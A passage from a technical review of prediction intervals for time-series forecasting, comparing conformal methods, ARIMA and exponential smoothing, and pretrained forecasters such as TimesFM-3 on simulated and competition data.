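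Adaptation widens the intervals even when the error distribution stays the same, because the working level keeps moving around the right value. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, derived a formula for the extra width when errors are exchangeable and γ is small. For normal errors at the 90% level, it gives intervals about 0.5% wider with γ = 0.01 and 2.6% wider with γ = 0.05.

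### Block conformal prediction

Block conformal prediction treats stretches of consecutive points, instead of single points, as exchangeable. Keeping neighbours together preserves short-range dependence. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, introduced the method in a form that refits the model for every candidate outcome. The cheaper split version, which Stocker and colleagues tested, fits the model once:

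1. Cut the calibration period into blocks of B points.
2. Choose a candidate value y for the next outcome and compute its absolute error.
3. Rearrange the blocks in every permitted way, and each time record the error that lands in the test position.
4. Compute p(y), the share of arrangements whose recorded error is at least as large as the candidate's.
5. Keep y in the prediction set if p(y) is greater than α.

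Using blocks of one point is the same as the ordinary ranking argument and gives the plain split interval. The study used non-overlapping blocks of two and three points.

### Results on the stationary processes

The AR(1), ARMA and changing-variance series are stationary, meaning that their distribution is the same at every point in time. Plain split conformal prediction, all the weighted versions, EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference covered close to 90% of outcomes on these three series. EnbPI gave the widest intervals, and the other methods' intervals were about equally wide. Stocker and colleagues conclude that the plain split method is sufficient for stable series.

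For independent errors, the formula based on the Beta law gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.7 percentage points for mean coverage over 50 replications, each with 300 calibration errors and 300 test outcomes. For the 50-point window, the margin is about ±1.3 percentage points. The study can therefore show that a method's coverage is roughly right, but it can't rank methods whose coverage differs by less than one percentage point.

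EnbPI's extra width is hard to explain. Stocker and colleagues think it likely comes from variance introduced by the bootstrap. But averaging 25 least-squares fits, each with a few coefficients and 300 observations, gives almost the same forecast as a single fit, so with well-behaved errors the widths should differ by well under 1%.

Block conformal prediction visibly under-covered on all three processes, and the method doesn't explain this either. Moving whole blocks amounts to ranking the new error against every second or third calibration error, so there are 150 or 100 errors to compare. That is enough for 90% coverage when errors are close to independent. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated AR(1) errors, using blocks of one point and refitting the model for each candidate value, and coverage stayed very close to 90% over a wide range of dependence.

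One possible cause is that the code ranks the average error of each block. Averages have fewer extreme values than single errors, so with blocks of two this mistake would reduce coverage to about 83%. However, it would also reduce coverage after the mean shift to about 75%, but the reported figures are between 81% and 84%. The cause remains unclear, and the result is weak evidence against block methods in general. Stocker and colleagues suggest that the block size may need more careful tuning.

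On the changing-variance process, an interval can have the right average coverage but cover too few outcomes when the variance is high. The standard deviation of the next value is 0.63 when the current value is 0, and 1.55 when it is 2. A constant interval that covers 90% overall has a half-width of about 1.40. It covers about 97% of outcomes after a value of 0 and about 63% after a value of 2. None of the five methods, as tested, uses the current value to set the width, so their good average coverage on this process is little evidence of how they perform in a high-variance period.

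### After the mean shift

When the mean rose by one unit at the first test point, coverage fell to about 84% for plain split conformal prediction, to 81% for the 50-point window, and to between 81% and 84% for block conformal prediction. Stocker and colleagues report that coverage stayed at or near 90% for exponential and linear weighting, for EnbPI at every refresh rate, and for adaptive conformal inference at every step size.

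Even the 84% needs explaining, because if the forecaster kept predicting the old mean, its errors after the shift would be normal with mean 1, and an interval of ±1.645 would contain only 74% of them.

The likely reason is that the forecaster's formula has no constant term. When the series has a mean other than zero, a regression without a constant can only reproduce that mean by putting positive coefficients on past values. With p lags, the coefficients add up to about

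S = pμ₀² / (1 + pμ₀²)

After the shift, the past values are one unit higher on average, so the forecast rises by S, which offsets part of the shift. The remaining bias is (μ₀ + 1)(1 − S). The paper gives neither μ₀ nor p, but plausible values reproduce the result. Five lags and μ₀ = 0.5 give S = 0.56, a bias of 0.67 and coverage of 84%. One lag and μ₀ = 1.2 also give coverage of about 84%. With μ₀ = 0, the coefficients would be close to zero and coverage would be 74%. This explanation is an inference from the published formulas.

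The same assumption explains the window's coverage. The missing correction lowers it by about 2 points on a stable series and by slightly more after the shift, to between 81% and 82%.

According to the description, the methods with exponential and linear weights calibrate on points 301 to 600, all from before the shift, so no weighting of those errors can account for a change at point 601. The two methods should therefore cover about as many outcomes as plain split, or slightly fewer.

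The other two recoveries can be checked the same way. Adaptive conformal inference responds to the shift through its misses, but with γ = 0.001 and a miss rate of 16%, the working level falls by only 0.001 × 0.06 × 300 = 0.018 over the whole test period, from 0.100 to 0.082. EnbPI keeps a pool of 300 errors, so post-shift errors fill it completely only at the end of the test. The table compares the reported figures with rough calculations for normal errors, starting from 84% coverage.

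| Method | Reported coverage after the shift | Coverage expected from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Plain split | about 84% | 84% (the starting point) |
| Window of 50 | 81% | 81–82% |
| Exponential or linear weights | at or near 90% | 83–84% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.001 | at or near 90% | 85% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.005 | at or near 90% | 87–88% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.01 | at or near 90% | 88–89% |
| EnbPI, refreshed every 1 or 10 points | at or near 90% | 87% |
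| EnbPI, refreshed every 100 points | at or near 90% | 86% |
| Block conformal | 81–84% | 84% |

The faster adaptive versions could be described as "near 90%", but the results for exponential and linear weights and for γ = 0.001 don't fit that description. EnbPI's wider intervals may have made up some of its shortfall.

The released code may do something that the paper leaves out, most simply adding each new test error to the weighted calibration set. The introduction to conformalForecast, an R package for conformal forecasting, uses the method this way, with weights of 0.99 on a calibration set that rolls forward. With such updating, both weighting schemes would average about 88% coverage after the shift. But a rolling 50-point window would also recover, because it would contain only new errors after 50 steps, yet its reported coverage is 81%. The code would therefore have to update the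 errors for two of the weighting schemes and not for the third. This is again inference, and until someone settles the question, the study is not good evidence that weighting alone repairs coverage after a sudden shift.

Barber and colleagues provide better evidence, because their simulation added new errors at every step. They used series of 2,000 points whose regression coefficients changed abruptly at points 501 and 1,501, refitted the model each time and averaged over 200 replications. Unweighted full conformal prediction covered 83.5% of outcomes with an average width of 5.99. Exponential weights of 0.99 raised coverage to 88.4% and width to 6.83. On independent data with no change, these weights widened intervals by only about 2%. When the regression also gave more weight to recent data in the changing series, coverage was 90.6% and width fell to 4.13. The study by Stocker and colleagues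 excludes this adaptation of the forecaster by design.

### Running time

Stocker and colleagues rank plain split and weighted conformal prediction as needing the least computation, with about the same amount for each. Adaptive conformal inference needs moderately more because it recalculates a quantile at each step, and EnbPI needs much more because it trains 25 models. The ranking in their conclusion omits block conformal prediction.

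These times are averages over all processes for a forecaster that takes almost no time to fit. With a slow forecaster, the extra quantile calculations would add little to the total time. EnbPI would still need 25 fits, though it doesn't refit the forecaster as new observations arrive.

### The 2022 simulation of dependent errors

Adaptive conformal inference and EnbPI received each test outcome as it arrived, while plain split conformal prediction kept the width it had calculated at point 600. Zaffran and colleagues had called this kind of comparison unfair three years earlier, because it compares a long-range forecast with a short-range one. For the main comparison in their own simulation, they therefore refitted and recalibrated plain split on the newest points at each step.

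Their outcome depended on five of six random predictors through a fixed nonlinear function, plus noise from an ARMA(1,1) process:

εₜ₊₁ = φεₜ + ξₜ₊₁ + θξₜ

Here ξₜ is independent normal noise. They set φ and θ equal and tested values of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A random forest made the forecasts from the six predictors alone. Because it had no access to past noise, its forecast errors kept the dependence, whereas the autoregression in the 2025 study removed most of it. Each of 500 runs had 200 initial points and 100 test points, with a 90% coverage target.

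Refitted split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage only when φ and θ were below 0.9, and its coverage fell further as dependence grew. The frozen version did clearly worse. EnbPI under-covered as dependence rose. Adaptive conformal inference maintained its coverage up to quite strong dependence, but it needed a well-chosen step size when φ and θ were 0.99. AgACI, a version introduced by Zaffran and colleagues, runs 30 step sizes in parallel and combines their limits according to past performance. It covered at least 89.8% in every setting and had the smallest median width among the methods that reached the target.

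Comparing methods by median width favours the adaptive ones. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the working level from 0.1 below zero and make the next interval infinite. Rare infinite intervals have little effect on the median width, but even one makes the average infinite. When Zaffran and colleagues replaced infinite widths with a large finite value and averaged the widths, AgACI and the version with γ = 0.05 looked less efficient.

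The design meant to isolate dependence by holding the long-run variance of the noise at 10, along with the regression function and the forest's settings. The appendix, however, gives the variance as

σ²(1 − 2φθ + θ²) / (1 − φ²)

where σ² is the variance of ξₜ. For the process as they define it, the middle term should be +2φθ. If the simulation had used the printed formula, σ² would have been 10 in every setting, and the true long-run variance would have risen from 10.4 at φ = θ = 0.1 to about 1,980 at 0.99. The intervals would have become many times wider. Zaffran and colleagues report that all methods gave smaller intervals at 0.99, so the sign is probably a misprint and the variance was probably constant as intended.

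Even with the total variance held constant, more of the noise becomes predictable from its own past as dependence rises. At 0.99, the unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 3.16 for the noise as a whole. A forecaster that modelled the noise could in principle issue intervals 14 times narrower than one that ignored it. The 2023 paper on the R package *AdaptiveConformal* reuses this design with series of 600 points and also uses a random forest fitted to past data.

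### No parametric interval

Both simulations compare conformal methods only with one another. The four processes that Stocker and colleagues simulated are simple enough that we can estimate how a parametric interval would have done.

On the AR(1) and ARMA series, the errors are normal or very nearly normal. A normal interval would match plain split in coverage, and with 300 errors their widths would differ by a fraction of 1%. After the mean shift, the normal interval would also cover about 84%, because its width would still be based on errors from before the change.

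On the changing-variance process, a normal interval with one constant standard deviation would be about 5% wider than the plain split interval and cover about 91%, because the values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A parametric interval from a fitted ARCH model would recalculate the standard deviation for every forecast. Its width would be 2.1 after a value of 0 and 5.1 after a value of 2, and it would cover close to 90% in both cases. Its average width would be about the same as the constant interval's. The two would therefore look nearly equal on a chart of average coverage against average width, which is how Stocker and colleagues present their results, but the ARCH interval would have the better interval score.

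## A pretrained forecaster against ARIMA and exponential smoothing on nine simulated processes

A study from Alexandria University in autumn 2026 compared parametric intervals with those of TimesFM-3, a neural network, but left out conformal methods. TimesFM-3 is a time-series foundation model, which means that its developers trained it once on many series and users apply it to new ones without further fitting. Google Research released it on August 31, 2026. It has 330 million parameters, and its training data included more than a trillion points, among them Wikipedia page views, Google Trends queries and artificial series.

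*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares a pretrained forecaster with exponential smoothing, some simpler methods and ARIMA, the standard family of models that forecast a series from its own past values and past errors.

### Why public data would not do

A pretrained model can do well on a test series because that series was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) checked which of 401 datasets had been used to train or fine-tune 22 pretrained forecasters. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used for any of them.

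Overlaps between training and test data are hard to spot because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same series. Amazon's forecaster Chronos, for example, trained on solar-power records from every US state, while the benchmark GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama records at different sampling intervals. Information can also leak when the two sets share no series. A model that trained on a German share index through the Covid crash can reuse the shape of the crash when it forecasts an American index over the same weeks.

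Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) later found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*. They confirmed value by value that 299 stretches of US rain-gauge data appear in the files used to train Chronos, then compared the model's loss on them with its loss on neighbouring gauges outside those files. The gauges in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After an adjustment for difficulty, any reduction in loss from being in the training files was at most about 5%.

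Yang and colleagues also planted copies of series in the training data of several models. Where copying had a detectable effect, it took between 8 and 80 exposures, and they estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of the gauge records about once. The bound applies to one model family and one kind of data, so it doesn't rule out an effect on other benchmarks.

The simulated series cannot have been in the model's training data, because they did not exist when it was trained. That data may still have included series from the same types of process, because part of it was artificial. Ebrahim and colleagues could not measure this overlap and base no conclusion on which way it might have affected the results.

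### The nine processes

They chose processes that range from those where a classical model is exactly right to those where none is:

- **ARIMA is correct.** There are four of these: an autoregression with coefficient 0.7, an ARMA(1,1) process, an ARIMA(1,1,1) process whose level wanders and drifts upward, and a seasonal ARIMA process with a 12-month cycle.
- **Exponential smoothing is correct.** The series has a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, all of which change slowly.
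- **ARIMA is correct for the mean but not the variance.** An autoregression has GARCH(1,1) shocks, so the next variance is 0.1 plus 0.1 times the last squared shock plus 0.85 times the last variance.
- **Neither is correct.** One series jumps by ten noise standard deviations 70% of the way through its history. Another grows along an S-shaped curve towards a plateau. The third is intermittent demand, which is zero with probability 0.7 and otherwise one unit plus a Poisson number with mean 4.

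Each process produced series of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations, with 200 replications per length, for a total of 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 steps.

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods and measures in a protocol on September 8, 2026, 22 minutes before their computer wrote the first forecast file. They did not deposit the protocol with an outside registry, and its first public timestamp is from the next day. They later added the longer-horizon test and most of the tests on real series, and they label these as later additions.

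### Where the intervals come from

Automatic ARIMA chooses a model by searching over numbers of lags and differences, and automatic exponential smoothing by searching over types of trend and seasonality. Each classical method then computes its prediction interval from the chosen model, assuming normally distributed errors. The 80% interval is the forecast ± 1.28 estimated standard deviations of the forecast error.

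TimesFM-3 estimates nine quantiles of each future value, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, without assuming an error distribution. Its point forecast is the median, and its 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

A network can learn such points by minimising the pinball loss, which Yang and colleagues list as part of the training loss of two earlier TimesFM models. For the 90% point, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the estimate and 0.1 for each unit it is below. If the estimate is 580, an outcome of 600 gives a loss of 18 and an outcome of 500 gives a loss of 8. The average loss is smallest when outcomes exceed the estimate 10% of the time.

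Adding the pinball losses for the 10% and 90% quantiles and multiplying by 10 gives exactly the interval score of the 80% interval. A model trained on pinball loss is therefore trained on the measure used to evaluate it, while the classical models are fitted to likelihood or squared error.

The nine outputs also limit the comparison, because TimesFM-3 doesn't supply the 5% and 95% points that a 90% interval needs. The widest level available was 80%, which can hide the weaknesses of normal intervals. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, their coverage fell short at 99% but not at 80%. The study therefore doesn't test how either family behaves in the tails.

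### How averaging hides errors in coverage

Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at every series length. The classical methods' intervals covered less than 80% with 24 observations and at least 80% with 96 or more.

Average coverage was much closer to 80% than coverage in the individual scenarios. TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1% across scenarios, and those above 80% offset those below it. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute difference from 80%, which was 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for ARIMA and 10.1 for exponential smoothing.

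Chance accounts for part of these distances. With 200 series of 12 steps each, even a perfectly calibrated method would have an average distance of 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on how strongly the 12 outcomes in a series move together. The remaining error is substantial for all three methods.

The table gives coverage and interval scores by process, averaged over the four lengths. The interval scores are scaled by the typical size of past changes in the series, and lower is better.

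| Process | Coverage: TimesFM-3 | Coverage: ARIMA | Coverage: exp. smoothing | Score: TimesFM-3 | Score: ARIMA | Score: exp. smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% | 6.05 | 6.36 | 7.67 |
| ARMA | 81.7% | 76.6% | 87.4% | 6.86 | 6.98 | 9.09 |
| ARIMA with drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% | 21.24 | 22.03 | 22.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 5.69 | 5.65 | 11.04 |
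| Smoothing with trend and seasons | 81.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 3.98 | 4.29 | 6.51 |
| Level break | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 4.55 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| S-shaped growth | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 4.55 | 5.17 | 5.91 |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 3.54 | 4.40 | 4.50 |
| Changing variance | 80.7% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 5.67 | 5.82 | 7.07 |

Exponential smoothing's coverage averages 79.0% over the nine processes, which looks close to nominal, but it ranges from 61.8% to 98.7% on individual processes. ARIMA averages 79.4%, or 77.0% if the level-break process is excluded.

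The level-break process shows why high coverage can be a fault. Across series lengths, every classical method covered 96.6% to 99.9% of outcomes, with intervals about twice as wide as those of TimesFM-3, which covered 82.8% to 88.9%. The jump inflates the estimated variance. With 24 observations, it adds at least 4.3σ² to an average squared one-step error that would otherwise be roughly σ² to 2σ², where σ is the noise standard deviation. The jump probably also makes the fitted model overestimate how much the level varies, which widens the intervals at later steps.

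TimesFM-3 had the best interval score in 22 of the 36 scenarios. Averaged over lengths, it beat all the classical methods on seven of the nine processes. The exceptions were the drifting process, where an average of three classical methods did slightly better, and the seasonal ARIMA process, where the seasonal naive forecast did best. That forecast repeats the value from 12 months earlier and scored 4.58, against 5.65 for ARIMA and 5.69 for TimesFM-3.

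### Why the correct model didn't always win

In theory, no method should beat a parametric interval from the correct model with known parameters. ARIMA is the correct family for the processes in the first four rows of the table, yet its intervals covered too little in all four and scored better than TimesFM-3's in only one.

Automatic ARIMA has to choose the number of lags and differences from the data. Ebrahim and colleagues also ran an ARIMA that was given the true numbers and estimated only the coefficients. Its point forecasts beat TimesFM-3's in 15 of the 16 scenarios with a pure ARIMA process. On the three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, having to choose the orders raised the error of automatic ARIMA by 10% to 14%, which the interval formula does not account for.

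Seasonal series of 24 observations were the extreme case, because they contain only two yearly cycles. Automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model for them. Exponential smoothing didn't choose one for any of the 200 series generated by a seasonal smoothing process, and its forecast errors on these series were 2.7 times those of the seasonal naive method. On series with at least four cycles from the seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's errors were 21% to 24% smaller than TimesFM-3's. The classical methods failed because they had to estimate their models from short series, and a forecaster who knows that the data are seasonal could avoid many of these failures.

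### Changing variance and intermittent demand

Ebrahim and colleagues had expected the classical intervals to cover too few outcomes on the changing-variance process, but only ARIMA's did, at 76.0%. Changing variance can explain little of this shortfall, because ARIMA's coverage was almost as low on the first two processes, where the variance is constant. A normal interval with the right average variance would cover about 82% of one-step outcomes on the changing-variance process, because the process's mildly heavy tails raise coverage at the 80% level.

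Average coverage is also a poor guide to coverage in turbulent periods, which the study doesn't report separately. The interval scores were 5.67 for TimesFM-3 and 5.82 for ARIMA, which suggests that neither had a large advantage.

On intermittent demand, coverage near 80% is misleading. The true 10% and 90% points are 0 and 6 units, but the range from 0 to 6 contains 93.6% of outcomes because demand comes in whole units and is so often zero. TimesFM-3's coverage of 81.8% is therefore closer to the nominal level than the true interval's coverage. TimesFM-3 scored better than the classical methods, whose normal distributions put probability on negative demand. But the deciles of each series' own history gave a slightly lower average pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. This benchmark ranks past values much as a conformal method ranks past errors, and independent demand is the most favourable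 case for it.

### Longer horizons and real series

In a later test, Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the nine processes with a horizon of 48 steps. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over steps 25 to 48, and ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. Exponential smoothing stayed at 78% to 79%, though this is again an average over processes.

The worst failure was on S-shaped growth with 200 observations, where the series had flattened at a value of about 200 before the forecast began. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and its error over the 48 steps was more than three times ARIMA's. Two other pretrained models also forecast a decline.

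Results on real data were mixed. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, tested from up to three starting dates each, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes, against 80.1% for the average of three classical methods. But TimesFM-3 had the lowest pinball loss of the six methods, at 0.363, against 0.365 for that average and 0.374 for ARIMA. M4 data may have been in the model's training set, so the study also used 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ended. On these, TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83.8% of outcomes and ARIMA's covered 91.3%, with almost identical pinball losses of 0.242 and 0.241. All 101 series share the same 18 months of economic history, so they are weak evidence of how either method's intervals would cover outcomes in other periods.

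### Time and licence

TimesFM-3 is pretrained, so it does not have to be fitted to each series. On seasonal series of 96 observations, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, and exponential smoothing took 0.11 seconds. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on a processor running 12 threads. Those 12 threads together may use more processor time than exponential smoothing. TimesFM-3 also takes up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, even for a single series.

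The released TimesFM-3 weights are licensed for non-commercial use only. A shop that wanted to forecast its sales with a pretrained model would need either a separate agreement with Google or a model with a permissive licence, such as TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-2.5's intervals covered 81.2% of outcomes on average in the main simulation, about the same as TimesFM-3's, but only 70.7% over steps 25 to 48.

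### Conformal calibration around a pretrained forecaster

A pretrained model can also serve as the base forecaster for a conformal interval. It needs no fitting, so most of the past data can go into the calibration set. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) tested this with split conformal prediction at a 90% target.

One experiment used 2,232 hourly values of electricity demand in Texas. The pretrained models used 512 of these as context, which left 1,720 for calibration. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, used 80% of its usable data for fitting and had about 400 forecast errors for calibration. For the next 24 hours, intervals around Chronos-Bolt, a fast version of Chronos, covered 91.3% of outcomes with an average width of 3,953, while those around LightGBM covered 89.0% with an average width of 5,655.

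The larger calibration set can explain very little of this 30% difference in width. For independent normal errors, calibrating on 400 errors widens the interval by about 0.3%, according to the approximation by Das and colleagues. Better point forecasts must account for nearly all of the gap. Chronos-Bolt's average error was about 45% smaller than LightGBM's.

A longer calibration period didn't guarantee better coverage. With 8,760 hours of data, coverage for Chronos-Bolt was 86.3%. Achour and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to errors that are not exchangeable. Each figure comes from only 20 test windows, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

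They used only the models' point forecasts and did not test the intervals that some of these models already produce. Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, made that comparison for one-step forecasts at 80%. For each new forecast, their own conformal method, RareCP, finds past errors from similar circumstances, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and takes the lower and upper limits from them separately. It also adjusts its working level after each outcome, as adaptive conformal inference does.

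The table shows their results for TimesFM-2.5 on ten datasets and on a set of 22 that includes those ten. Widths and scores are in units of each dataset's standard deviation.

| Interval around TimesFM-2.5 | Coverage (10 sets) | Width | Score | Coverage (22 sets) | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own quantiles | 83% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Split conformal | 79% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 77% | 0.46 | 1.08 |
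| Adaptive conformal inference | 80% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 79% | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| RareCP | 80% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Replacing the model's own intervals with split conformal ones made the score 17% worse on the ten datasets and 23% worse on the 22. The same replacement worsened the score of TiRex, another pretrained model, from 0.59 to 0.72 on the ten datasets, although coverage (80% to 79%) and width (0.39 to 0.36) changed little. The score worsened because TiRex varies the width of its intervals with the difficulty of each forecast, and split conformal prediction discards that information.

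RareCP recovers much of this information from past errors. It beat TimesFM-2.5's own intervals on the ten datasets used to tune its settings, but not on the 22 datasets, where its coverage fell to 75%. Heurich and colleagues also wrapped ARIMA. ARIMA has its own intervals, from the normal-theory formula, but they describe it as having none, so their results leave out the parametric comparison.

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, studied how coverage varies over time. They applied Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM to bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution, forecasting up to 16 steps ahead. For each method, they calculated coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and measured its typical distance from 80%. Even a perfect method with independent misses would typically be off by about 4 points through chance.

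The models' own intervals often had good average coverage but poor coverage in particular periods. For bike rentals, coverage over 100 forecasts sometimes fell below 60%. Four conformal methods, including EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference, mostly made this worse. In 35 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and horizon, coverage stayed closer to the 80% target over time with the model's own intervals than with any of the four methods.

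Conformal calibration improved average coverage where it was badly off. On electricity demand 9 to 16 steps ahead, TimesFM's own intervals covered only 66.4%. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage to 78.7% and increased the median interval width by 47%.

Cho and Matteson's own correction is parametric. It summarises the model's nine deciles as one standard deviation, divides past forecast errors by it, and fits a GARCH model to the result. If recent errors have been larger than the pretrained model predicted, the next interval widens in proportion. On the same electricity forecasts, the corrected intervals had 80.0% coverage and a median width 33% greater than the originals. In 34 of the 36 combinations, their coverage stayed closer to 80% over time than that of the pretrained model's own intervals.

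The correction helped less at 95% nominal coverage and at longer horizons, where adaptive conformal inference became competitive on the river data. According to Cho and Matteson, this is because GARCH forecasts return quickly to the average variance and the assumed error distribution matters more in the tails.

Researchers have yet to try several other conformal methods on these models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists three, including one that corrects for forecast bias and one that covers a whole path of future values at once. Achour and colleagues suggest another, conformalized quantile regression, as a way to improve their study. It starts from the model's own limits and shifts them by a calibration error chosen by rank.

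## Conformal and parametric intervals around one ARIMA forecaster on 3,000 sales series

Unlike Heurich and colleagues, Sabashvili compared ARIMA's own normal-theory intervals with conformal ones. The January 2026 benchmark covered seven conformal methods and more than 3,000 monthly sales series. By then parametric intervals had a poor record on real data. Much of the evidence came from the M competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982.

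### Parametric intervals in the M competitions

The first competition used 1,001 series. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) measured the share of values that fell outside the intervals of standard methods. This share was close to what theory predicts on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on new data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

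In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals for exponential smoothing covered only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. If the errors were normal, they must have been 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the formula assumed.

The shortfall varies with the data. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports that 90% intervals from automatic ARIMA contained 75.7% of outcomes in one category of the third competition, M3, and 90.0% in another. In the first category, intervals from exponential smoothing contained 81.5%, as did those from Theta, a simple method that combines smoothing with a trend line. Simulating the future from the fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing models gave even narrower intervals than the formula did.

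M4, held in 2018, was the first M competition to evaluate prediction intervals. Entrants forecast 100,000 series and could add 95% intervals, which the organisers judged by a scaled interval score and the absolute coverage difference. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) defines the absolute coverage difference as the distance between actual and nominal coverage, so 91% and 99% coverage score the same.

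The two most accurate entries in M4 combined statistical methods with machine learning. They also got the 95% intervals right, and the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* describes them as the first methods the organisers knew of that did so.

These two entries took 6 and 32 days to forecast the 100,000 series on standard hardware, while repeating the last value took 12 seconds, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Standard statistical methods fall in between. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, timed single fits on long monthly M4 series at 0.45 seconds for exponential smoothing and 1.1 seconds for automatic ARIMA. At those speeds, 100,000 series would take about 13 and 31 hours on one processor thread.

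### What the usual formula leaves out

The ARIMA formula accounts only for the random shocks that will arrive before the forecast date, and treats the model as known and correct. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (Free Range Statistics, 2016) lists these shocks as the first of five sources of error.

Zaborowski and colleagues note that the standard deviation from R's automatic ARIMA leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the model's coefficients. For one-step forecasts, estimating k coefficients from n observations multiplies the error variance by about 1 + k/n. With five coefficients and 60 months of data, the standard deviation rises by 4%, and a nominal 90% interval that omits this increase covers 88.6%. This is a small part of the shortfalls above.

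The choice of model matters more. An automatic search tends to pick a model whose errors on the past data happen to be small, and then uses those errors to set the interval's width. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, tested the effect of giving the search more models to choose from. They forecast 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions 18 months ahead and scored the 95% intervals. The maximum order in the table is the largest total number of autoregressive and moving-average terms the search allowed. Lower is better in the last three columns.

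| Pool of models | Candidates | Point forecast error | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, maximum order 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.97 | 0.03 |
| ARIMA, maximum order 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.73 | 0.14 |
| ARIMA, maximum order 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.76 | 4.3 |
| ARIMA, maximum order 6 | 210 | 0.935 | 8.89 | 48 |
| ARIMA, maximum order 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.11 | 255 |
| Exponential smoothing, reduced pool | 8 | 0.942 | 8.20 | 0.37 |

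Increasing the number of candidate models from 15 to 495 made the interval score 4% worse and took almost 1,800 times as long. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the usual selection criteria don't penalise overfitting enough. ARIMA's best point forecasts were slightly more accurate than those of exponential smoothing, but its best interval score was 6% worse, so the problem lies in how ARIMA sets the width.

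Choosing the wrong model can also distort how the interval widens with the horizon. Suppose sales follow a random walk, so that the standard deviation of the error 12 months ahead is √12, or 3.46, times that of the monthly shock. In a short sample, the series can look like a stable autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, and the formula for that model gives a ratio of only 2.20. The 90% interval for that month would then contain at most 70% of outcomes.

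Non-normal errors, the third omission, matter less at the 95% level. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the normal interval still had about the right coverage at that level, so heavy tails alone can't explain coverage of 71% to 87%.

The last omission is that the process may change after the forecaster fits the model, which no formula based on past data can fully allow for. One would expect both changing processes and overfitted models to produce intervals that fit the past well and the future badly, as was found in 1987.

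Past forecast errors reflect some of the uncertainty that the parametric formula leaves out. If the forecaster reselects and refits the model at each past date, the errors include the effects of estimating coefficients and picking the wrong model. They capture changes in the process only if similar changes happened during the calibration period.

### The benchmark and its methods

Sabashvili used sales series from several countries and from sectors including fashion, restaurants, electronics and entertainment. Every method gave 90% intervals for the next 12 months around forecasts from automatic ARIMA. The parametric method used the usual normal formula. Three of the conformal methods were EnbPI, adaptive conformal inference and the conformal option in statsforecast, a Python forecasting library. The other four methods need more explanation.

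**Multi-step split conformal prediction** keeps a separate pool of errors for each horizon:

1. Fit the model to the early part of the series, forecast the next 12 months and record 12 absolute errors.
2. Move forward one month and repeat until the data run out.
3. Apply the ordinary split conformal rule to each horizon's errors separately.

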